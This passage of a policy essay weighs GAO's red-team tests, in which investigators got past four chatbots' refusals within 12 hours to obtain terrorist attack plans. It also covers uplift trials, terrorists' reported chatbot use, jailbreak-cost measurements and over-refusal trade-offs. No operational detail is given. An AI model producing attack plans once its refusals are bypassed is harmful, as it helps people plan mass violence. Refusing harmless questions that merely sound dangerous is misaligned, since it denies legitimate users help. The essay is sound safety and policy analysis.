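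A law could still set a standard short of perfection. Independent testing laboratories rate burglar-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled attack with tools. A regulator could require a chatbot to withstand a trained team for a set number of hours, or require the company to suspend the account before the team succeeds. All four chatbots would have failed a 24-hour standard in GAO's tests. It isn't known whether they could meet one, or how much doing so would burden other users, but testing could answer both questions.

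GAO's results support independent testing more than they support any particular standard. All four companies already had safeguards and policies, but only an outsider's tests, run from ordinary accounts, showed how long they would last. Maloy's view that developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release therefore seems reasonable, even to someone who doubts that the plans would have led to many attacks.

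If the three bills had been in force in spring 2026, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have made no difference to the tests. The other two might have, if examiners had looked for conventional attack plans, kept trying for hours as GAO did, and been authorized to hold back a model over what they found. An examiner who ran only a fixed list of prompts would have passed all four chatbots, because GAO's prewritten prompts failed on all of them.

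None of the bills will have any effect soon. This Congress ends in early January, when bills that have not passed lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the next one. Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. Apart from the emergency powers, most of it would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be September 2028 if it became law in March 2027.

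By then, smaller models may be able to do what the four leading chatbots did in 2026. The July FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it would let the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. That makes sense for a bill about catastrophes that only the most advanced models could cause. Assembling public information into a plan for a car bomb probably requires a much less advanced model. A person refused by a regulated chatbot could take the same request to a model below the threshold.

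## What the companies and the skeptics answer

The four companies replied to GAO in letters, which the agency printed at the back of its report. Anthropic wrote six pages, OpenAI four, Google three, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, one. In the comments that news outlets quoted, the companies dispute what the tests measured and whether the results still apply, but none denies that investigators obtained harmful material. Other skeptics doubt that the material matters because, they say, anyone could have found it with a search engine.

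### Four letters

Anthropic conceded the most. According to Mascaro, the company accepted in its letter that a persistent person who lies about why they are asking can get dangerous material from a chatbot, and said it was taking the result seriously. It had already gone further in June, when it said that every safeguard the industry uses is vulnerable to jailbreaks. Lichtenberg notes that GAO cites that statement in its report.

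But Anthropic also told GAO that it could not verify the findings, although ABC News reports that GAO shared them with the companies on request. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic received a summary of the results but not the conversations. OpenAI evidently had more detail, since it graded the individual responses.

Anthropic also objected to how GAO compared the models, according to FedScoop. Such an objection is reasonable, even apart from the small number of tests, because the investigators improvised many of their prompts, so two chatbots given the same task probably faced different questions. GAO removed some of the unfairness by hiding which company was which, but this also prevents readers from crediting or blaming a company for unusually good or bad safeguards.

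OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains." Its count of three unsatisfactory answers among 325 is the most specific evidence reported from any of the letters. However, the company graded the answers itself, and Brinsa reports that it used its current policy expectations as the standard. If GAO's plan came mainly from those three answers, OpenAI has few mistakes to correct. If much of the plan came from the other 322, the problem is harder, because the company doesn't regard those answers as mistakes and has no reason to train its model to withhold them.

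Even three in 325 is a long way from good enough against a patient user. For someone who sends 325 dangerous prompts to have only a one-in-20 chance of getting any bad answer, the failure rate would have to be about one in 6,300, nearly 60 times lower than OpenAI's figure. (This assumes that the answers are independent of each other, which they aren't, but it gives an idea of the distance.)

Google mainly responded that GAO had tested earlier models and that the company continues to improve them. SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" to make each release safer. Neither remark includes a measurement, so a reader can't tell whether the same investigators would need 12 hours today, or 100, or would fail altogether.

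GAO considered the companies' assurances but did not change its conclusion. It expects that "AI providers will continue to refine their safeguards", as Mascaro quotes the report, but it still considers the technology potentially dangerous as it stands now. Kevin Walsh gave reporters much the same answer, acknowledging that the companies describe misuse as a concern and a subject of continuing research. Promises about later products don't contradict GAO's findings about the ones it tested.

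### Layers inside the company

Anthropic wrote in its letter that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated." The company told GAO that it therefore layers its protections to improve the chances of preventing misuse. According to ABC News, all four companies said they have multiple layers of security.

A company that expects any one protection to fail accepts, at least in principle, the reading of GAO's results in which refusals are one layer of defense among several. It can't rely on refusals alone, but it can fairly say that getting past a refusal is not the same as defeating the whole system.

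But Anthropic was writing about layers it builds and runs itself, such as model training, classifiers and account monitoring. Those who see the chatbot as only one of several barriers are mostly thinking of obstacles that no AI company controls, such as chemical sales rules and guards at the target. GAO's investigators faced whatever layers each company had in place in spring 2026, and they got a plan from all four platforms. The tests are therefore evidence against the companies' own layered defenses, but they did not assess the obstacles outside the companies' control.

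The companies could reply that some of their layers of defense work slowly. If a company suspends an account and tells the police a few days after the user has obtained a plan, it may still prevent an attack planned for the following month. But if it suspends the account without telling anyone, the user remains free to carry on.

According to ABC News, Anthropic itself disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. The disclosure shows that the company looks for misuse involving conventional weapons and sometimes finds it. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because missiles are hard to build and the attempt could have failed for that reason alone.

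### Newer models and imperfect technology

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI told ABC News that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT." The results may therefore not describe the chatbots people use now, but the release of a newer version isn't enough reason to dismiss them. GAO needed months to consult experts, visit sites and hear from the companies, and AI companies replace their models faster than that, so the same objection would rule out any careful outside test.

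A new release does not guarantee better protection either. In its 2025 briefing, GAO mentioned researchers who said they had bypassed a new system's safeguards one day after its release and obtained instructions for an incendiary weapon.

A newer model is also usually a more capable one, which matters when it does give in. Suppose that better safeguards cut a persistent user's chance of getting a plan from 80% to 40%, while the better model writes plans that are twice as likely to work. The two changes cancel out, and the public is no safer than before. (These numbers are invented. The real improvement in safeguards could easily be larger than the improvement in plans, or smaller.)

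"Promises are not reruns," as Brinsa puts it, and rerunning the tests would be the obvious way to settle the matter. But a company that has seen the original conversations can train its model to refuse those particular requests, and the model would then do well on the same prompts without being much harder to fool. The testers would have to write new prompts, preferably with new scenarios, and keep trying for at least as long as GAO was willing to.

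The companies' other shared defense, FedScoop reports, is that models make mistakes or that the technology can't stop every harmful use. This is true, and GAO had said as much a year earlier. But it is equally true of a chatbot that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails every day. The public needs to know how much time and skill a bypass takes. GAO found in spring 2026 that it took little of either, less than 12 hours and some common techniques.

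### What the heaviest safeguards are for

Some dangerous requests face fewer layers of defense than others. AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. They report the results for individual models in documents usually called system cards or model cards. The misuse provisions in the frameworks that the four companies published in 2025 concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, and largely did not cover car bombs and rifles.

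Anthropic's practice shows most clearly the difference between banning a use and having a dedicated classifier for it. In May 2025 the company introduced stricter protections with its model Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen. It described these as narrowly focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A few months later it revised its usage policy, the rules that customers must follow, to explicitly ban help with high-yield explosives.

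OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It covered severe harm, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A vehicle bomb at a convention center would be a national tragedy but would fall well short of that threshold. For biology, OpenAI added a two-stage screen in July 2025 with its ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web. One program checks whether a conversation concerns biology, and if it does, a more capable one checks it for dangerous content.

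Google's September 2025 framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The maker of Grok, then called xAI, described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons.

The cyber category concerns hacking, so it doesn't cover an attack on an electrical substation with a drone or a rifle. These documents therefore left all four of GAO's plans mostly to ordinary refusals, general-purpose filters and account monitoring. The companies revise their frameworks often, and some may have extended their strongest protections since 2025. If they haven't, GAO tested the chatbots where they were less heavily defended, and its results don't show that a plan for a biological weapon would be as easy to get.

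The companies have a reasonable argument for dividing their effort this way. A pandemic could kill far more people than any bomb, and a strict classifier wrongly blocks fewer people when it covers a narrow subject. Suppose that 10,000 conversations a day touch on dangerous areas of virology, and that the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them. That inconveniences 100 people, many of them scientists who could apply for an exemption. If 10 million conversations a day touch on guns, drones, rental vans, fertilizer or crowded events, the same error rate would block 100,000 people, nearly all of them with ordinary questions.

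Still, conventional attacks happen far more often than biological ones. A company that ranks threats by the worst case will put its best safeguards on those with the fewest would-be attackers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act drew a similar line, so an ordinary bomb plot could fall outside both the strictest company safeguards and the law meant to back them up. This focus on the worst case also makes Anthropic's remark about layers less reassuring. It is sensible to assume that any single protection can fail, but how much that helps depends on how many others apply to a given request.

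### The search-engine objection

Some skeptics dispute the assumption that the chatbots gave the investigators anything useful. They argue that a chatbot that collects public information does roughly what a search engine does, and that nobody expects Google to ask why a user wants a map of the power grid.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the argument about weapons of mass destruction on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. He said that a language model doesn't help someone build a biological or chemical weapon if that person already has a search engine and a library. He was talking about the models of that time, which were much less capable than those GAO tested. Meta was also releasing open-weight models and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the reasoning applies at least as well to conventional attacks, about which there is far more public information.

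GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, which helps the skeptics' case somewhat. One of the plans also misplaced roads, an error that an ordinary online map would have avoided. In one respect the chatbots did better than a library, because they refused or redirected many of the prompts.

GAO answers with its comparison of hours to weeks or months. That comparison combines a claim about speed with a claim about synthesis (turning scattered facts into a plan), and the evidence is better for one than for the other.

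The argument that chatbots help by synthesizing information is fairly strong. A search engine returns pages, and the user has to decide which ones are relevant, notice where they conflict and fit them together. The chatbots did much of that work. One plan combined travel, purchases and a date chosen for the size of the crowds, according to Mascaro. Another included a timeline for both the preparation and the attack, and the grid plans included a map and a simulated image. None of these documents existed until the investigators asked for them. Unlike someone reading a library book, a chatbot user who doesn't understand an answer can also ask for a simpler one.

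The companies would also have trouble denying that this is useful, because they sell their products largely on the promise of saving people hours of research. GAO lists faster research among the benefits of generative AI, and people planning crimes would probably benefit from it too.

The claim about speed is plausible but unmeasured. If a planner using only a search engine needed two working weeks, or 80 hours, then 12 hours with a chatbot would be nearly seven times faster. If a competent person could do it in three working days, or 24 hours, the chatbot would only halve the time. A comparison group limited to search engines could settle the matter. That comparison is less clear than it was in 2024, though, because Google and other search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, and the group would have to ignore them.

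Speed can matter even when the information isn't new. GAO's 2025 briefing cites an academic study which found that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords or money, by more than 95%. How to write a fake bank email is no secret, so the danger comes from being able to write so many of them so cheaply.

Bombings are different, because writing the plan is only part of the work. If planning takes a tenth of the total effort, a 95% saving on it makes the whole attack less than 10% easier. If planning takes half, the saving is nearly 48%. The skeptics in effect assume that planning's share is closer to a tenth, and GAO that it is closer to half. Counting hours at the keyboard can't settle the question, because it doesn't measure how much difficulty remains once the plan is written.

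## Does a written plan bring an attack closer?

Nobody disputes that GAO's investigators obtained four plans, but people disagree about how much a plan helps an attacker. A chatbot that writes plans could make a large difference if many would-be attackers fail because they can't work out what to do, but it makes little difference if most of them fail at the building stage whatever they have read.

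### What would count as uplift

The simplest measure of uplift is a ratio:

uplift = chance of success with the chatbot ÷ chance of success without it

A ratio of 1 means the chatbot made no difference. GAO's tests provide evidence only about the numerator, because nobody attempted the same plans without AI. If the same investigators would also have produced four acceptable plans with a search engine, the uplift by this measure would be 1, though the time saved could still matter.

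The result also depends on what counts as success. Suppose that 40 of 100 beginners could put together a workable plan from the web, and that 4 of those could also build the device. With a chatbot, 80 get a workable plan, so the uplift in planning is 2. If the extra 40 people are as good with their hands as the first 40, then 8 people end up with a device, and the uplift in devices is 2 as well. But if the extra 40 are people who struggle with everything, there are still only 4 devices and the uplift is 1. (It could also be higher than 2, if the chatbot coached people through the building.)

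GAO did not compare plans made with and without a chatbot, but other researchers have done so for biological attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, reported in 2024 that experts rated attack plans about the same whether the teams writing them had the internet alone or a chatbot too. In a trial that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people using the model scored about 63% on such a plan, against 25% for people with only the internet. Chatbots probably became much more useful for planning between the two studies, but the studies scored plans differently, so their results don't show precisely how much.

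Other tests are less informative. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), the German broadcaster DW reports that the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests, based on real terrorist uses, to 27 AI models and got "genuinely usable" information 32% of the time. That figure measures how often the models provide such information, some of which may have been easy to find on the web.

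### Knowing how and having done it

People who doubt that better plans lead to more attacks usually cite tacit knowledge. Michael Kenney, an American political scientist, applied the idea to terrorism in a 2010 article, *Beyond the Internet*. He used the Greek words *techne*, for technical knowledge that can be written down as general rules, and *metis*, for practical know-how gained from experience, often in one particular place. Kenney argued that terrorists need both, and that websites can pass on techne but are a poor substitute for practice under someone who already has the skill.

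In June 2007, for example, a doctor and an engineer left two car bombs in central London, and neither went off. Both men must have been used to learning from technical texts, so trouble understanding written instructions is unlikely to explain the failure.

Know-how isn't the only thing missing, either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) accepts that AI seems to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but points out that knowledge has rarely been the only limit. A group also needs materials and organization, and it has to want to carry out such an attack. Groups that rely on local people for recruits and money have a reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter. (A lone attacker has no such reason, but has no organization to draw on either.)

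Kenney, however, was writing about web pages and manuals, which can't respond when a reader needs to know which of twenty steps went wrong. A chatbot user can describe the failure or send a photograph of it and ask what to try next, which is much of the help an instructor gives. Islamic State has already used "virtual planners" to coach attackers abroad through messaging apps. In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass sees lone attackers turning from these human planners to AI.

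But a remote coach knows only what the learner reports, and beginners often don't know which details matter. They also struggle to notice when the coach is wrong. An experiment can test how far these problems cancel out the benefit of being able to ask questions.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The largest public experiment comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a randomized trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and set them tasks that model how to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless.

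All 153 participants had internet access. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the classifiers switched off. They blocked AI tools for the other 76, including the AI summaries in search results. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone, without a protocol or a teacher, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

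The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks out of five: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Hardly anyone did, and the chatbots made no visible difference.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers assumed beforehand | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| What subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |
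| What happened | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main result is therefore good evidence against the dramatic improvement people expected, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

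The secondary results suggest a moderate benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out people who missed more than four sessions. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. By pooling the results, they estimated that chatbots multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The estimate's range is wide, from 0.74, which would mean that chatbots lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

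The earlier invented example of five barriers assumed that a chatbot's help doubles the share of people with enough skill, which raised the expected number of attacks from 5.4 to 10.8. An uplift of 1.4 would raise it to about 7.6, and the two ends of the range would give 4.0 and 14.1. A figure from virology can't be applied directly to bombs, but these results give some idea of how much the expected number of attacks depends on the uplift, which the best available trial could not estimate precisely.

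The trial supports the tacit-knowledge argument less neatly than its main result suggests. Experts expected beginners to find keeping cells alive very hard because it depends heavily on manual skill and close observation. Yet more than half of the people without chatbots managed it, and it was the task where chatbots helped most clearly. Assembling DNA depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often got these wrong, even though the task seems well suited to a chatbot. People with chatbots sent in their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the correct ones.

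So beginners had trouble with both bad information and a lack of manual skill. Newer models could reduce the bad information without improving manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single chatbot, so watching someone do the job apparently helped more than asking about it.

Over the eight weeks, the people using chatbots came to rate them as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. The forecasters had also been too optimistic. Evidently, it is easy to overrate a chatbot's help without having tried to use it in the lab. GAO's experts were also judging plans that nobody had tried to carry out.

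### From a virus to a car bomb

The results carry over to GAO's scenarios only in part, and some of the differences pull in opposite directions.

Making a virus is a long job with many ways to fail. Building a bomb generally takes fewer steps, and attacking a substation with a rifle involves no building at all. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a real obstacle to the two bomb plans but a much smaller one to the firearms plan, since many Americans already know how to shoot. For them, choosing the target and the approach is a large share of the work, and the chatbot did that part. The drone plan probably falls in between.

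The trial also left out much of what an attacker has to do. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, paid participants by the hour, and gave them no reason to hide from the police. In GAO's tests, the chatbots offered help with some of the tasks the trial left out, including avoiding attention. The trial could not have detected any benefit from such advice.

Participants in the laboratory could fail safely and try again, and they found out quickly if their cells had died. Someone who works with explosives may not get a second try. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes an interview in which a former Boko Haram fighter said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." When the first attempt can be fatal, good advice beforehand is more valuable, but bad advice is also more dangerous, and the chatbots in the trial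 gave a lot of bad advice.

The trial also used models from mid-2025, while GAO tested in spring 2026, and both sets of models are now out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. However, their participants could ask openly for what they wanted, with no classifier blocking them. An attacker using an ordinary account has to spend some effort disguising their purpose and getting past classifiers.

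### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed account of actual attackers using chatbots comes from Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. They came from both of its main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), which opens with GAO's tests, that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that the former members described using AI for years.

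They said that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and other tools to identify captured weapons, fix faults, improve bombs, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. Both factions had set up special units for this. Foreign trainers brought laptops and taught selected commanders to use the tools. Ordinary fighters generally had to pass their questions up to someone with access.

The chatbots mostly supplied advice. The factions already had fighters, captured weapons, experienced bomb makers and a place to test bombs. One former member told Juelich that AI advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. If so, the advice went to people who could try it, see the results and ask again.

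The motorcycles are the clearest example. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so its fighters could cross defensive trenches. Eighteen men died in training and eight made the jump. The newsletter writer Dexter Ingram, in *The Handler Was the App*, adds that the chatbot gave steps, while the group's mechanics tuned the bikes and the riders dug practice trenches. The group then captured the base it had been training to attack. The case strongly supports Kenney's argument, because the written steps were easy to get and eighteen men died developing the skill to use them. But the attack worked, and an organization willing to lose that many people can turn written advice into skill in a way that a man working alone can't.

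Other gains are harder to credit to AI. One former fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 men died, and said AI had taught the group that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. The group could have learned this from an army manual or from the 60 deaths.

GAO expects AI to help less skilled people in particular, by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may be true of writing a plan, but Juelich's interviews suggest that experienced people may gain at least as much when carrying one out. This may be because someone who already knows a field can ask better questions and recognize a wrong answer, as Hong and colleagues note in their report on the laboratory trial.

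ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so they should have known the subject well. But they were speaking from memory and may have exaggerated, or credited AI with things the group would have learned anyway. Members of two rival factions told similar stories, which makes wholesale invention less likely. According to HSToday, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

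### Attackers in Europe, North America and India

Chatbots also appear increasingly often in plots by individuals and small cells. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, keep a database of such cases and find that plotters mainly use AI to learn about subjects such as explosives and avoiding detection, make pictures of the planned attack, and refine their tactics in conversation. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has counted at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) examines twelve plots that chatbots supported. It opens with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with help from AI. Little else about that case is public.

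In cases where more is known, the chatbot often seems to have contributed little. On January 1, 2025, a truck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The driver shot himself just before the explosion and was the only person to die. Seven others had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about the law on buying certain materials. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The driver was also a serving US Army Special Forces soldier, and he presumably knew more about weapons and explosives than nearly all the lesser-skilled individuals GAO had in mind.

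In May 2025 a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who set it off and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had asked an AI chat program how to make powerful explosions. They also accused a second man of sending him large amounts of material and joining him for experiments in his garage some months before the attack. By their account, the bomber had supplies, practice and a partner with the same interests. The chatbot may have filled gaps or saved him time, but the public record doesn't show that he needed it.

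The car explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025 was far deadlier. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian investigators have described a network that included several doctors and had stockpiled a large amount of explosive material, so here too the people using the chatbot already had the means.

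The stabbing of three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 is at the other extreme. According to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, the attacker used ChatGPT to help with a manifesto. The manifesto may have helped spread his ideas, but a manifesto doesn't make a knife attack easier to carry out.

### What trials and cases can each tell

A trial can measure a chatbot's effect because its two groups differ only in whether they have one. But universities will not ask beginners to build car bombs, so the trials come from other fields, and the models tested are out of date by the time the results appear. Cases involve real attackers with real aims, but they don't show what the same attacker would have done without a chatbot. A case can therefore show that an attacker used a chatbot, but rarely that the chatbot made them more capable.

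Counting cases doesn't solve this problem. If a third of all adults use chatbots, roughly a third of plotters probably will too, even if the chatbots don't help them. The rise that Broekaert and Webber describe came as ordinary people were also adopting the technology. Broekaert and Clarke cite a theory by the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin that violent extremists tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple and easy to get. Chatbots fit that description well, so attackers would probably use them even if the benefit were slight. The count also misses any plotter whose conversations the police never find.

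It is fairly likely that chatbots make people better at planning attacks, and the effect is probably growing. It is much less certain that they help people complete attacks. For a beginner who wants to build a bomb, a reasonable guess is a modest improvement like the one in the laboratory trial, though better models could increase it. The effect may be larger for people who already have skills or an organization behind them, and for attacks that need little building, such as the firearms attack on the grid. Lack of skill does least to stop these people, which weakens the argument that later barriers will catch whoever gets past a refusal. The trial and the known cases also don't support the expectation that chatbots will turn large numbers of amateurs into bombers.

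Some of the uncertainty would be easy to remove. GAO could give the same two scenarios to a second set of investigators, with the same number of hours but only a search engine, and have its experts rate all the plans without knowing which were written with a chatbot. Testing the building stage is harder, but researchers could do it without having anyone make a weapon. They could give beginners a lawful project of similar difficulty, such as a small engine or a radio-controlled machine, and let half of them use current chatbots.

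## Can refusals be made strong enough to matter?

If chatbots make people even modestly better at planning attacks, stronger refusals would be worth having, provided that companies can build them. GAO's four bypasses don't show whether they can. Refusals may always be weak, because nobody can reliably infer a stranger's motive from typed words. Or they may be weak now only because companies have put most of their effort into other threats. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both views. The tests also suggest a limit to what any company can achieve by improving its own chatbot, because anyone can download models that hardly refuse at all.

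### Tech Against Terrorism's tests

In July 2026, the British watchdog Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot test of 27 AI models, which gave it usable help about a third of the time. It followed the pilot with a much larger test in October.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes the nonprofit's self-funded pilot, which tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The testers asked each question once and did not try again after a refusal. Hadley, who directs the program, calls this close to the easiest test a model could be given, so the models probably refused more often than they would with a persistent user.

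The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the material. Counting both groups as refusals would inflate the refusal rate to 72%.

The pilot's testers counted help as usable only if it went beyond what a web search would return. They ran equivalent searches, collected what a competent person would find in a similar time, and graded the difference. GAO made no such comparison, so the pilot is useful evidence against the objection that the same help is available from a search engine. But the testers compared texts, and a better text does not always make its reader more capable.

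Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), the press release for the pilot, ranks Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, as the safest models, with China's MiniMax close behind. The four lowest-ranked were two models from the French company Mistral and two open-weight models with their refusals deliberately removed. Claude also did best in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's tests, discouraging violent planning in 76% of responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

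The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons or acquiring firearms. Hadley suspects developers trained their models on the questions they expected. If so, refusals are weak partly because of choices developers could change. Some of the difference may be deliberate, though, since far more people have an innocent reason to ask about buying a gun than about making a bomb.

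The October test covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). In some requests, the user began by saying they were a terrorist who intended mass harm. The pass mark was very strict. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject". Three in five models failed, but that doesn't show that most models usually help terrorists.

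Suppose that 300 of the requests concerned such subjects, and that a model answered one in 300 of them fully, on average. It would have about a 63% chance of failing, despite handling more than 99% of the requests correctly. A strict standard makes sense, but the failure rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would get a dangerous answer. The rate also depends on which models the testers chose. They included some without working refusals, and all of those failed.

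### How much effort a bypass takes

A safeguard that somebody can always get past may still be useful if getting past it takes long enough. Three organizations have measured how much difference stronger safeguards make.

In early 2025, Anthropic tested its classifiers with 10,000 machine-written bypass attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed its experts as they looked for a bypass in two models released six months apart, and published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a "universal" bypass, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

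| Measurement | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: attempts that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| AISI: expert time to find a universal bypass for biology | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| FAR.AI: cost of finding a universal bypass | $58 | More than $14,000 |

The improvements are about twentyfold in the first row, fortyfold in the second and more than two hundredfold in the third. This is good evidence that refusals and classifiers can be much stronger than most companies have made them. In FAR.AI's test, the $58 model was Grok 4.5. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood everything the testers tried. FAR.AI says every weakness it found has a known defense that some other company already uses, and concludes that security is now limited by companies' choices rather than by technology.

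That argument convincingly explains why some companies do worse than others, but it is less convincing as a claim that safeguards can be made to hold against anyone. AISI found a universal bypass in every system it tested. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying, and four got through all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. FAR.AI itself warns that holding up in its test does not certify a model as secure, because it tried only a selection of attacks. The $14,000 is an estimate of the minimum an attacker using its tools would have to spend, and an expert might need less.

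The measurements also address a somewhat different problem from GAO's, so the effort needed to get a single car bomb plan could be much lower than the table suggests. All three concentrated on the subjects with the heaviest safeguards, such as biological weapons, though FAR.AI included explosives. A universal bypass is more than most attackers need. GAO's investigators wanted one plan from each chatbot, and they got it in under 12 hours from earlier versions of the same four products.

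Even so, added effort could stop many people. Suppose that one would-be attacker in five gives up after each hour without success. If a bypass takes ten minutes, 96% of them will still be trying when they find it. If it takes seven hours, only 21% will be. The stronger safeguard would then keep a plan from more than three-quarters of the people who wanted one, although everyone who persisted got past it. (The rate of giving up is invented, and the people who persist may well be the most dangerous.)

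This benefit largely disappears if people switch chatbots when they get stuck, as FAR.AI expects them to. By its figures, someone who gives up on a $14,000 bypass for one chatbot can look for a $58 bypass for another.

### What stricter refusals cost other users

A novelist who wants a believable plot or a security planner deciding where to put guards may ask a chatbot how somebody would attack a crowded building. A chatbot that refuses everyone who asks stops the attacker, but it also denies help to the novelist and the planner.

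Tech Against Terrorism's pilot shows how much models' answers depend on what users say about themselves. The testers asked the same questions with different stated purposes. The models complied with 17% of requests when the user admitted to a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. Hadley sees this as a structural weakness, since anyone can claim to be a researcher. But developers also want their models to help real researchers, and a model that ignored stated purposes would have to treat researchers and attackers the same way.

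A classifier's developer faces the same choice when setting the score at which it blocks a conversation. Suppose that a million people ask about attacks on crowded places, and that ten of them intend to carry one out. At a moderate setting, the classifier might block eight of the ten and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. At a stricter setting, it might block nine of the ten and 5% of everyone else, or about 50,000. Blocking the ninth attacker would mean turning away 40,000 more innocent users. A company might reasonably accept that to prevent a massacre, but the stricter setting wouldn't prevent one if the ninth attacker got the same help from another chatbot.

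Researchers have measured wrongful refusals in two main ways. The first is to ask harmless questions that sound dangerous. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues built a test called XSTest from 250 such questions, including how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, while OpenAI's GPT-4 refused about 6%. Cui and colleagues later compared a few dozen models on a much larger set and found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Ranking the models by each kind of refusal gave a correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

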